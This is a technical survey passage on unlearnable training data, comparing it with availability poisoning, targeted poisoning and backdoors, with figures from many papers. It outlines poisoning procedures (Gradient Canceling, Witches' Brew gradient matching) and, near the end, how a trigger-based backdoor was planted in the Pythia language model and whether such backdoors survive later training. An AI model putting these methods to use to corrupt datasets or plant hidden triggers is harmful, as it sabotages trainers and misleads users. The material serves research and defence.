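Huang and colleagues originally proposed that a network learns nothing from an image whose loss is already close to zero. The arithmetic of cross-entropy supports this. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that label's score is p − 1. The gradient is −0.5 at p = 0.5 but only −0.01 at p = 0.99, so an easy image barely changes the parameters. This explanation can't account for why adversarial examples also work as unlearnable data, since PGD makes those images harder for a trained model. It also doesn't explain what the network learned that made the images easy.

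The usual explanation for unlearnable data is that networks learn the perturbation as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is useless or misleading elsewhere. If so, adding a training image's perturbation to a different image should make the network predict the training image's label. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tests this by adding randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images and measuring how often the network predicts the label that came with the perturbation. Networks did so 99.52% of the time with autoregressive noise and 88.49% of the time with noise from neural tangent generalisation attacks (NTGA).

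A variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training scored only 17.97%. That noise may work only with the image it was made for. If so, a "shortcut" would be more complex than a pattern stamped on top of a picture.

#### Linearly separable noise

In 2022, Da Yu and colleagues made the shortcut account more precise. They found that a linear classifier could predict the class label from the noise for every method they examined, and suggested that this property makes the data unlearnable. Deep networks would then learn the noise first because it is simple. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test by subtracting each clean image from its altered version and fitting a linear classifier to the difference. The classifier labelled about 100% of the noise correctly for nearly all methods, but only 39.58% for autoregressive noise, the counterexample mentioned earlier.

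The counterexample shows that the perturbations don't have to be linearly separable. They may still have to be simple in a broader sense, because a small two-layer convolutional network can separate autoregressive noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" may describe the perturbations better than "linearly separable".

The classifier's score also depends on whether it is given the noise alone or the whole altered image, which is what a trainer would have. On the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues, the classifier scored 100% on the noise and 62.40% on the images in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and 86.53% and 56.96% in tests by Zhu and colleagues. The two groups disagree much more about images altered with NTGA, reporting 31.48% and 95.02% respectively, so these scores seem to depend heavily on how the experimenter prepares the data and fits the classifier.

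Zhu and colleagues also object that if a linear shortcut fully explained the effect of error-minimising noise, it would be odd for a linear classifier to lose so little accuracy. Training on images with this noise lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on clean images from 39.13% to 32.09%, while a ResNet-18's fell from 94.45% to 24.17%.

#### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose that unlearnable data works by reducing *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For two variables A and B with discrete values, it is

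I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

and it is zero when knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Here A is the network's internal features for clean images, and B is its features for the altered versions. If mutual information is low, the network represents the two kinds of image in largely unrelated ways, and what it learned from the altered images won't carry over.

Mutual information is hard to estimate when there are hundreds of features, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto random directions and averaged the estimates. The average was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with error-minimising noise and 0.587 with the noise of Fowl and colleagues. Three other estimators gave the same general pattern. Across methods, the rank correlation with the fall in accuracy was 0.78 for the fall in mutual information, 0.03 for the linear separability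 of the noise and 0.28 for the linear separability of the altered images.

The gap between these correlations is smaller than it looks, because the 0.78 includes random noise, which lowers neither quantity much, while the other two leave it out. On the same nine methods, the published figures give a correlation of 0.70. That drops to 0.57 without Zhu and colleagues' own method, which they designed to reduce mutual information.

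Their better evidence comes from changing the noise directly. When they gave the error-minimising procedure an extra term that lowers mutual information, clean accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. Their own method, which pulls the features of all images in a class together, reduced it to 9.95%.

A fall in mutual information isn't enough to ruin a model, though. With error-minimising noise, the estimate fell by 0.072 under ordinary training, and accuracy fell by 70 percentage points. Under adversarial training the estimate fell by 0.073, but accuracy fell by only about half a point. The account also comes close to restating the problem, because a network that responds to the noise instead of the bird will represent clean and altered birds differently. The measure doesn't explain why the network came to rely on the noise.

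#### Induced linearity

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes another mechanism, in which the noise makes a deep network behave more like a linear model, which keeps it from learning complex features. The evidence comes from FGSM attacks, which work best on models that respond roughly linearly to small changes. An FGSM attack limited to 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 percentage points when half of the training images were altered, compared with 28.0 points when the model was trained only on the clean images. All eight methods tested made networks more vulnerable, including autoregressive noise, which added about 25 points.

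Vulnerability to FGSM is an indirect measure of linearity, because a network that relies on faint patterns would probably be easy to fool with small changes whether or not it was close to linear. The network in this example also scored 89.73% on clean images, so any linearity the noise induced hadn't stopped it from learning. Linearity alone would not push a network down to 20%, since a linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached 39.13% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

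*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* computes noise using a linear classifier as its only surrogate. This takes about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 still fell from 92.11% to 12.77% when it was trained on the perturbed data. Noise designed around a linear model is therefore enough to make data unlearnable, although the explanation for why it works is less well supported.

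#### What the explanations have in common

The evidence best supports a fairly loose account, in which a network relies on something in the altered images that predicts their labels but doesn't work on clean images. This can be an artificial pattern or, in adversarial examples, real features of another class. The difference affects what the network retains. After every pass through the training data, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the final-layer test described earlier. The internal features of networks trained on Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples kept improving even as accuracy on clean images collapsed. With autoregressive noise, useful features appeared in the first few passes and then deteriorated. Sample-wise error-minimising noise left features that gave at most 39.56% accuracy, little better than those of an untrained network.

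Adversarial examples gave the lowest accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' comparison, so an owner who only wants to spoil a classifier trained on her scraped pictures might prefer them. But an owner who doesn't want a company to learn anything from her pictures has reason to prefer error-minimising noise.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers that start with random parameters. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a company fine-tunes a large vision-language model, which answers questions about images and has been pretrained on huge collections of pictures and text. Such a model can recognise a sparrow before it trains on the photographer's files, so it may fit her data using what it already knows, without learning the shortcut. Their method alters both the image and its text, and steers the model's attention toward the alterations.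 It lowered performance consistently across nine open models, which suggests that shortcuts can still work after pretraining if the noise competes with existing knowledge.

### Why one test can't replace the other

A tester can use the same altered files in two experiments. To find out whether they are adversarial examples, the tester runs them through a model trained on clean data and counts the mistakes. To find out whether they are unlearnable, the tester trains a new model on them and measures its accuracy on clean images.

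An attack that works well on a trained model can do only moderate damage as training data. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, an FGSM attack with a limit of 8/255 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean images from 90.83% to 14.51%. When Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images with the same limit, it still scored 76.35% on clean images. They also trained a network on images with PGD noise computed on an adversarially trained surrogate, and it scored 81.79%.

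A perturbation can also make data unlearnable without fooling a trained model. Huang and colleagues point out that trained networks generally tolerate small random noise. But when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each class its own random pattern within the 8/255 limit, a ResNet-18 trained on the images scored 10.03% on clean ones, no better than guessing. Error-minimising noise is an even clearer case, because it is designed to push a model toward the correct label. In the two-feature example, the owner's perturbation had no effect on the classifier trained on clean data.

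To check whether the protection works, the photographer would have to train a network on her altered pictures and test it on different, unaltered pictures. Uploading the altered pictures to an existing bird-identification app wouldn't show whether the protection works, even if the app misidentified the birds.

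## Telling unlearnable data from availability poisoning

Unlearnable data and availability poisoning have the same mathematical objective, but Li and colleagues distinguish them by intent in their survey. They regard unlearnable data as a way to protect data and availability poisoning as sabotage.

Many technical papers don't make this distinction. Fowl and colleagues call their method an availability attack, the person who alters the data a "poisoner" and the model trainer a "victim", although they propose using the method to protect people's data from scrapers. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also sort attacks by intent, but they mean the effect an attacker wants, such as worse overall performance or an error on one input, so they list an earlier data-protection method from Fowl's group among the untargeted attacks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring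 the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduce unlearnable examples separately, as a way to protect user data, but treat them mathematically as the special case of poisoning in which somebody alters the entire training set.

### Whether intent shows in the data

Suppose the photographer makes her three thousand bird pictures unlearnable and uploads them. Suppose instead that a rival of the app company licensed the original pictures, ran the same program with the same settings, and uploaded the results to damage the app. The files and any model trained on them would be identical in both cases, so no test of either could distinguish protection from sabotage.

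Wrong labels suggest availability poisoning, since unlearnable data keeps the correct ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses label flipping (giving training examples incorrect labels) as its example of indiscriminate poisoning. But correct labels don't rule out availability poisoning, because an attacker can poison data without changing its labels.

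The same party can also have both motives. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media company might alter its users' pictures both to protect their privacy and to keep the competitive advantage of holding so much data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people could use unlearnable data for anti-competitive or malicious purposes. Motive may well matter to a court, but evidence of it has to come from outside the dataset, for example from a public campaign's statement of its aims.

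An observer can measure other things: how much of the training set somebody altered, which inputs the model gets wrong, and whether the altered data made the model worse than it would have been without them. The last comes closest to the distinction Li and colleagues want to draw, because an owner who only wants protection needs the trainer to gain nothing from her data, while a saboteur needs the data to make the trainer's model worse.

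### The clean-subset baseline

Let C be the unaltered part of a training set, U the altered part, and A(S) the clean test accuracy of a model trained on S. The effect of the altered data is

Δ = A(C ∪ U) − A(C)

A(C) is the *clean-subset baseline*. Protection succeeds if Δ is zero or less, and sabotage succeeds only if Δ is clearly negative.

Huang and colleagues made this comparison by adding sample-wise error-minimising noise to a random share of CIFAR-10. They trained one ResNet-18 on the mixture and another on the clean part alone. With no images altered, accuracy was 94.95%.

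| Share altered | Clean part alone | Mixture | Δ, in points | Δ as a share of the gain from unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | +0.63 | 53% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | +0.54 | 23% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | +2.13 | 41% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | +2.55 | 24% |
| 100% | None | 19.93% | – | – |

High accuracy on a mix of clean and altered images can't show that the noise failed to protect the altered ones. On CIFAR-10, the model scores 19.93% when all the images are altered and 86.85% when 80% of them are, but training on the clean 20% alone already gives 84.30%. If the owners of the other images had deleted them instead of altering them, their protection would have been perfect and the model would still have scored 84.30%.

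The small gains do suggest, though, that the noise left the images with some value. With 80% altered, the trainer did 2.55 points better than if the owners had deleted their images. The same images without noise would have added 10.65 points, so the noise removed about three quarters of their value. The last column of the table shows this calculation for each mixture. The result is unreliable at 20%, where unaltered images would have added only 1.2 points and small random differences between training runs could change it a lot. Huang and colleagues conclude that altered data will not contribute to training, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

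Some of the gain may come from additional training updates. Huang and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 model for 60 passes through its data. The mixture contains five times as many images as the clean fifth, so the model trained on it received about five times as many updates. Training both models for the same number of updates would show how much of the 2.55 points came from the content of the altered images.

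Fowl and colleagues use the same comparison. They call their method poisoning but judge it by the protective standard, counting it as effective if adding the altered data doesn't significantly improve on the clean data alone. With 10% of CIFAR-10 clean, a model trained on the mixture scored 85.34%, which was 3.04 points higher than the 82.30% from the clean part alone. The gain shrank to 0.33 points with 20% clean and became a loss of 0.28 points with half clean. On ImageNet, a gain of 2.63 points with 10% clean became a loss of 1.59 points with half clean.

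These results could leave a data owner fairly satisfied, but they would disappoint a saboteur, because altering half of ImageNet lowered the trained model's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

#### Choosing the right baseline

Both models in the comparison need the same training procedure, because differences between laboratories can be larger than the effect being measured. A ResNet-18 trained on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 scored 84.30% for Huang and colleagues but 87.90% for Fowl and colleagues. Comparing the first group's mixture with the second group's baseline would make a gain of 2.55 points look like a loss of 1.05.

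This is a problem for *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), which compares six methods at nine levels of protection. Its own method sometimes falls slightly below the baseline, for instance 92.37% against 92.56% with 40% of the images altered. But its baselines at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they were probably reused. If so, the 0.19-point gap could come from a difference in training.

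The same paper also tests training on images passed through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, including some of the noise. With 80% of the images altered by class-wise error-minimising noise, a model trained on the filtered mixture scored 83.93%, while one trained on only the filtered clean images scored 77.30%. The altered images therefore added 6.63 points after filtering. Without filtering, they added 2.93 points, raising the score from 84.30% to 87.23%. Comparing the filtered mixture with the unfiltered clean images would wrongly suggest complete protection, because filtering also reduces what a model can learn from clean images. The trainer still had no reason to filter everything, since the unfiltered mixture gave the higher score.

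Pretraining makes a bigger practical difference. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10. When error-minimising noise had been added to 80% of the images, training on the full mixture gave 80.52% accuracy, and training on only the clean images gave 73.88%. The gain of 6.64 points is about 65% of what unaltered images would have added, compared with 24% in Huang and colleagues' experiment. For another method, transferable unlearnable examples, the figure was about 90%. These results don't fit the paper's comment that models gain little from the altered images.

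*When Priors Backfire* also introduces noise designed for pretrained networks. The method adds one class's noise to images of other classes and adjusts it until the surrogate model classifies by the noise and ignores the image. With this noise, the gain with 80% of the data altered was only 1.07 points. So an owner's protection depends partly on whether the trainer starts from scratch, which the owner can't control and may not know.

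### When somebody alters a whole class

In the experiments above, every class still had some clean examples. Huang and colleagues also altered all the training images of birds in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. With class-wise noise, the model misclassified almost all clean test images of birds, while its accuracy on the other classes was largely unaffected. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* repeated the experiment with its own noise, and accuracy on birds fell to nearly 0%.

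The clean-subset baseline, a model trained only on the nine clean classes, would never predict "bird", so its accuracy on birds would be zero. If a model trained with the noisy bird pictures also has near-zero accuracy on birds, it has learned almost nothing from those pictures about recognising birds. The model trained with the noise misclassified birds as other classes but rarely classified anything else as a bird, as one would expect if it had learned to predict "bird" only when the noise was present.

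If a model missed every bird but kept 94.95% accuracy on the other nine classes, its overall accuracy would be about 85%. That is close to the accuracy of a model trained on a mixture with 80% of all images altered at random, which can still recognise every class. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to measure accuracy for each class separately.

Making a whole class unlearnable doesn't always protect it throughout training. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added an unlearnable "ship" class to CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes. The model recognised up to 60% of clean ships early in training, then lost the ability. They suspect the model could do this because ships share features with other classes. A trainer who saved the model at the right moment could have kept some of that ability.

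These results mean that the photographer can reduce what her sparrow pictures contribute to the app, but she can't stop the app from recognising sparrows, because other people's sparrow pictures are clean. She could prevent recognition only of a bird that nobody else had photographed. A person's face is closer to that case, since someone who controls all the available pictures of herself controls an entire class.

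### The face recognition study

Huang and colleagues tested this with WebFace, a collection of face photographs of 10,575 people. They chose 50 people at random, replaced all their training photographs with unlearnable versions, and left the photographs of the other 10,525 clean. To imitate a user with limited resources, they computed the noise with a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 people from a different collection. They then trained a larger network with a different architecture to identify the person in a photograph.

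The network recognised the protected people in 16% of clean test photographs and everyone else in 86%. Fowl and colleagues repeated the test with class-targeted adversarial examples and reduced recognition of the protected people to 8%. They generated the noise using a model already trained on WebFace, and an ordinary user is less likely to have such a model.

This protects the 50 people while barely reducing the model's overall accuracy. They make up less than 0.5% of the identities, so if everyone had the same number of test photographs, a drop in accuracy from 86% to 16% for those 50 would lower overall accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

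The protection didn't carry over to face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The system turns each photograph into a set of numerical features and checks whether the two sets are similar enough, rather than choosing a name from a list. Huang and colleagues used the trained network to produce the features and tested it on 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person. Verification still worked well on the protected people, though less well than on the others.

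The network had learned to distinguish faces by training on the 10,525 clean identities, and it can also distinguish faces it has never seen. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough to train a good feature extractor. Deleting the 50 people's photographs wouldn't have prevented verification either.

Huang and colleagues had to alter all of WebFace to stop face verification. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a matching pair of faces gets a higher similarity score than a non-matching pair. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a separate set of faces, the AUC was 0.9975 after training on clean data and 0.5321 after training on fully altered data.

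By the clean-subset standard, the noise worked, or mostly worked, in the partly protected version. But people probably wanted to keep a camera system from identifying them, and the noise didn't do that, because an operator who had one clean photograph of a protected person could compare it with new footage. The study also assumes that every training photograph of the person is altered, so it doesn't cover someone whose unaltered pictures are already online.

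### Poisoning with a small share of the data

A saboteur seldom controls 80% of a training set. Fowl and colleagues note that early availability attacks, which worked best on simple models such as support vector machines, often changed only a small part of the data. Later work on neural networks turned to altering all of it, largely because researchers were interested in secure data release. Researchers have also continued to study indiscriminate poisoning of small shares of the data, and their results look quite different.

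Lu and colleagues leave the trainer's clean data intact and add poisoned examples to it. They state the amount relative to the clean data, so 3% means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones, or about 2.9% of the mixture. The clean-subset baseline is therefore the accuracy of a model trained on the full original dataset, and success means a fall below it. Their method, Gradient Canceling, works as follows:

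1. Take a trained model and corrupt its parameters directly, which gives a set of bad parameters w to aim for.
2. Compute g(w), the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at w. Training would normally follow this gradient away from w.
3. Adjust the poisoned images until their average gradient h(w) cancels it, so that g(w) + εh(w) ≈ 0, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

With the gradients cancelled, w is a point at which training can settle. The labels of the poisoned images stay as they were.

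A ResNet-18 scored 94.95% on clean CIFAR-10. Adding 3% poisoned data lowered the score by 13.73 points, adding 10% lowered it by 16.40 points, and adding as much poisoned data as clean data lowered it by 18.33 points. Two older methods lowered the score by only 5.54 and 6.01 points at 3%.

Lu and colleagues also derived a minimum ratio of poisoned to clean data, below which no choice of poisoned examples can lead training exactly to a given set of parameters w. For the ResNet-18, they estimated this ratio at 1.29, so an attacker would need more poisoned data than clean data. The corrupted parameters they were targeting lowered accuracy by 21.69 points, and 3% poisoned data caused well over half of that drop without reaching those parameters.

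By contrast, when Huang and colleagues altered 20% of CIFAR-10, the model did slightly better than one trained on the clean part alone. One likely reason is that images with error-minimising noise produce small gradients, so the clean images determine most of the training. Gradient Canceling does the reverse and gives a few images large gradients that oppose those of all the others. The difference doesn't seem to come from whether poisoned images are added to the clean data or replace some of it. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 3% poisoned data lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 9.55 points when added and 9.62 points when it replaced clean data.

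The saboteur's results depend on generous assumptions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that most such attacks, including their own, require detailed knowledge of the trainer's model and access to the clean training data, neither of which the photographer has. The poisoned images can also differ from real ones by far more than 8/255. When Lu and colleagues restricted pixel values to the range found in clean MNIST images, the small network's accuracy loss fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points. A defence that removes the most unusual training examples reduced it further, to 4.36 points.

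The share of altered data therefore helps to tell the two apart, but it isn't enough without the comparison. A small share that causes a large loss of accuracy points to poisoning designed to work even when most of the data is clean. A large share that causes no loss is consistent with protection, but also with a failed attempt at sabotage.

### Protection that works by causing a loss

Some researchers who want to protect data aren't satisfied with a Δ of zero. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, require a model trained on a mixture to perform badly, or at least worse than one trained without the altered examples. By the standard used above, this requirement defines sabotage, although their stated purpose is to help people who share personal photographs.

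Their method raises the *Bayes error*, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

Bayes error = 1 − E[max over c of p(c | x)]

Here p(c | x) is the probability that an input x belongs to class c. If pictures that look a certain way are sparrows 70% of the time and wrens 30%, even the best possible classifier will get 30% of them wrong. The method estimates these probabilities from the labels of nearby training examples, then moves each example, within the size limit, in the direction that raises the estimated Bayes error. In a demonstration with two classes of points on a plane, most points moved toward the opposite class, and the estimated Bayes error rose by 28%.

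Training on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave an accuracy of 91.16%. Adding images altered by existing methods raised it to 92.51%, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues say defeats the purpose of making data unlearnable. Adding images altered by their own method instead lowered it to 69.68%, a loss of 21.48 points. This is a larger loss than Lu and colleagues achieved with equal amounts of poisoned and clean data, although the two experiments used different training set-ups.

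The word "provably" in the title refers only to a proof that the procedure won't lower the estimated Bayes error of the altered data. The proof doesn't show that models trained on that data will do badly on clean test images, because a classifier can do well on those even if the training classes overlap more than before. The evidence for that harm is experimental.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues reject a gain of 1.35 points because the trainer still benefits from data used without permission. A Δ of zero would be enough to prevent that gain, but their method goes much further. The extra loss also affects people outside the dispute. If the photographer could do this to the bird app, it would get worse at identifying birds in everyone's pictures, including those of contributors who gave the company permission. She would probably need to control a large part of the app's training data, which is unrealistic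 for one person but not for a photo-sharing site that alters every upload.

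## Telling unlearnable data from targeted poisoning and backdoors

Unlike attackers who use availability poisoning, those who use targeted poisoning or backdoors want the model to do well on ordinary inputs so that somebody deploys it.

### Poisoning one chosen image

Suppose a rival wants the app to label one photograph of a rare hawk "sparrow". The rival could upload that photograph with the wrong caption, but a person checking the captions would catch it. Clean-label methods avoid this by altering pictures of real sparrows, whose captions remain correct.

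An early method, *feature collision*, changes the sparrow pictures until a network's features for them nearly match its features for the hawk. A network that learns to label those pictures "sparrow" then tends to label the hawk the same way. This works when a company fine-tunes an existing network whose features hardly change. It usually fails when the company trains a deep network from scratch, because the new network doesn't have the features the rival matched.

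Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, matched gradients instead of features. If the mislabelled hawk were in the training set, it would push the parameters in a certain direction at each step. The rival alters the sparrow pictures so that together they push in nearly the same direction:

B = 1 − cos(∇L(x₀, y′; θ), Σ ∇L(x_i + δ_i, y_i; θ))

Here x₀ is the hawk photograph, y′ is "sparrow", the sum runs over the altered sparrow pictures, and the gradients are taken with respect to the parameters θ. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree, so the rival wants B close to 0. The procedure is as follows:

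1. Take a network already trained on clean data and hold its parameters fixed.
2. Choose a small number of training images that really belong to class y′.
3. Adjust their perturbations over 250 steps to lower B, randomly cropping and flipping the images at each step so that the effect survives when the trainer does the same.
4. Repeat from eight random starting points and keep the set with the lowest B.

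Gradient Canceling, the availability attack by Lu and colleagues, also works through gradients, but it uses them to keep the whole model at a bad set of parameters. Gradient matching makes a small change to the training gradients that changes how the model classifies one photograph, without otherwise affecting training.

Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) by up to 16/255 per pixel value, twice the usual limit. They tried ten target images and trained eight new ResNet-18 networks for each. The networks gave the target the attacker's label 90% of the time, compared with 1.25% for feature collision in the same set-up. Any other wrong label counted as a failure.

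The success rate depends heavily on the conditions. In a benchmark of 100 cases with the usual limit of 8/255, the basic version succeeded 45% of the time on a ResNet-18 but only 8% on a VGG-11, a network unlike the one used to compute the noise. On ImageNet, altering one in every 2,000 training images within the same limit fooled a ResNet-18 in 80% of cases.

### Planting a trigger

Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, a method for putting backdoors in image classifiers, in 2017. According to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (2024), it was the first backdoor attack and used easily visible square patches, like the one in the earlier sparrow example. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) shows a stop sign that a classifier misreads when the square is on it.

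Later triggers are harder to spot. Some are invisible, some vary from image to image, and some are ordinary things already in the picture, so the attacker changes only the labels.

You can't tell from a perturbation's appearance which technique produced it either. Huang and colleagues confined their class-wise noise to a 16-by-16 patch, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, and placed it at a random spot on each training image. The labels stayed correct and the noise stayed within 8/255. A network trained on these images reached only 19.19% accuracy on clean ones, so a patch can make data unlearnable. An 8-by-8 patch was too small and left accuracy at 87.23%.

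A backdoored model stays accurate because many of its training images lack the trigger. A network trained on plenty of sparrow images without the square has to learn what sparrows look like, and it also learns to associate the square with the sparrow label. If every sparrow image contained the square, the network could rely on the square alone.

Recent work has moved to language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. They inserted a three-word trigger into English documents and replaced the next 300 tokens (word fragments) with a German translation. The model was meant to switch to German only after the trigger.

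They measured three things:

- Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts after which the model switches language.
- Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger after which it doesn't switch.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but different phrase after which it doesn't switch.

Attack success reached about 100%, and clean accuracy did not fall. Near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat when entire training batches were poisoned, but it recovered quickly with further training on clean text. One poisoned model scored within a percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks and an eighth without a published reference score. Comparing the two models on those benchmarks would give a buyer no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

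### Reading the two measures together

Clean test accuracy misses targeted poisoning. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the usual difference between two training runs. A company's own test set probably wouldn't contain the hawk photograph. Clean test accuracy also misses backdoors, because clean test images don't carry the trigger.

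Attack success rate has a different limitation: it doesn't measure whether the model learned anything from the altered data. Suppose the photographer ran gradient matching on her sparrow pictures and the app then mislabelled the chosen hawk every time. Her attack success rate would be 100%, but her pictures would be unprotected because the app would still have learned about sparrows from them.

A high attack success rate can even come from a model that ignores the trigger. A broken classifier that labels everything "sparrow" has a success rate of 100% when "sparrow" is the attacker's label. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the rate at which the model gives that label anyway, using only inputs from other classes:

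lift = P(attacker's label | trigger) − P(attacker's label | no trigger)

The broken classifier has a lift of zero. In the earlier two-feature example, the lift is about 65 percentage points for the classifier trained on altered data and about 96 points for the backdoor set by hand.

Measured results for the three techniques look like this:

| Technique | Share of training data altered | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
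|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning by gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 1% | No noticeable loss | 90% |
| Language-switching backdoor, Pythia | 10% to 50% of each poisoned batch | No loss | About 100% |
| Unlearnable data, sample-wise error-minimising noise, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 10.00% | 99.91% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise on part of CIFAR-10 | 80% | 87.23% | Roughly 75% |

The 99.91% for the unlearnable data comes from Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. They added noise made for one image to an image from another class and measured how often the network chose the noise's original class. The network's clean accuracy was no better than guessing, which shows that this dataset isn't a backdoor, although the attack success rate alone would suggest one.

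The last row is harder to classify. It combines two experiments in which Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same kind of mixture, once to measure protection and once to test whether the noise worked as a trigger. The clean fifth of the data trained the network to recognise the images, and the altered part trained it to respond to the noise. The result is a usable model that responds to a trigger, as in the two-feature example with 91% of the data altered.

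### Whether unlearnable data plants a trigger

Li and colleagues distinguish unlearnable data from backdoors with three claims, each of which needs correcting. They write that unlearnable data plants no hidden trigger, that it degrades performance on all inputs, perturbed or clean, and that its effect is hard to reverse, whereas a backdoor can usually be removed.

The experiment by Zhu, Yu and Gao is strong evidence against the claim about triggers, because the noise almost always decided the label of the image it was added to, as a trigger does. Across seven kinds of noise, the network chose the noise's class at least 99.53% of the time and the picture's real class at most 0.18% of the time. It also classified the noise almost perfectly when there was no picture underneath.

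Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a similar test. They used three kinds of class-wise noise as triggers and varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images that carried them. Error-maximising noise had an attack success rate above 75% when 20% of the images carried it. Random noise and their own error-minimising noise reached a similar rate only when at least 80% of the images carried it. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that their method differs from a backdoor.

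The test shows that error-minimising noise is an inefficient way to plant a trigger, but the noise still works as one when most or all of the data carries it, which is also when the data is unlearnable. The result for error-maximising noise should worry data owners more. Protecting a fifth of a dataset with it may leave the trainer with a usable model whose predictions the noise can steer, although Huang and colleagues don't report that model's clean accuracy.

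The claim may hold for some methods. In the earlier test of transferred perturbations, a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training made the model predict the noise's label on new images only 17.97% of the time. Li and colleagues could also mean that the owner does not intend to control the model later. That is usually true, but the model will respond to the noise whoever supplies it.

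Other authors go to the opposite extreme and class unlearnable data as a kind of backdoor. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "clean-label and triggerless backdoor approach". But the paper also describes backdoor attacks as inserting falsely labelled examples with a concealed trigger. A method with neither false labels nor a trigger barely fits that description, and "triggerless" is also wrong for most of the noise that Zhu, Yu and Gao tested.

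"Triggerless backdoor" has another meaning. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the attacker tampers with dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The attack takes effect when certain neurons are off, so any clean input can trigger it. It had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and reduced the model's performance by only 0.2%, whereas unlearnable data is meant to reduce performance sharply. Geiping and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as a backdoor that one specific image triggers.

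The view that unlearnable data and backdoors share a mechanism is better supported. Zhao and colleagues treat unlearnable data as an application of backdoor methods, and *Be Persistent* (2024) traces both to shortcut learning after finding similar signatures in the structure of the trained networks. They are still different techniques. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) classes both as special types of data poisoning but distinguishes them by whether the trained model still performs well on clean data, a difference its users would notice.

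### Whether perturbed inputs suffer too

Networks trained on unlearnable data perform badly on clean inputs but not on perturbed ones, as Sadasivan and colleagues found with their blurred images. In tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao, networks trained on five kinds of unlearnable data scored between 10.02% and 15.27% on clean images but at least 99.98% on unseen images carrying the matching noise. They define a dataset as unlearnable if a network trained on it does well on perturbed validation images and badly on clean ones.

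Not all clean inputs have to suffer either, since Huang and colleagues could make birds unlearnable with little effect on the other nine classes.

A tester who accepted the claim could see nearly perfect accuracy on perturbed images and conclude that the protection had failed, even though accuracy is usually that high when the protection works.

### Whether either effect can be undone

Li and colleagues describe backdoors as typically revocable because removing the trigger mitigates the attack. If they mean removing the trigger from the input, the model does then behave normally, but the attacker decides which inputs carry the trigger. Filtering out the poisoned examples before training would also work if the company can find them.

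Removing a backdoor from a trained model is less reliable. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) showed that someone with access to a backdoored classifier can construct other working triggers without knowing the original, so a repair aimed at one trigger may leave others working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested fine-tuning on correctly labeled images containing such alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, the alternative triggers' attack success rate stayed above 95% for three of the backdoors tested, including BadNets, but the method worked on a fourth.

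Further training on clean data gives mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In one run the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each equal drop took several times as much training as the one before. The backdoors they planted during pretraining didn't survive the kind of later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors did survive it, particularly in larger models.

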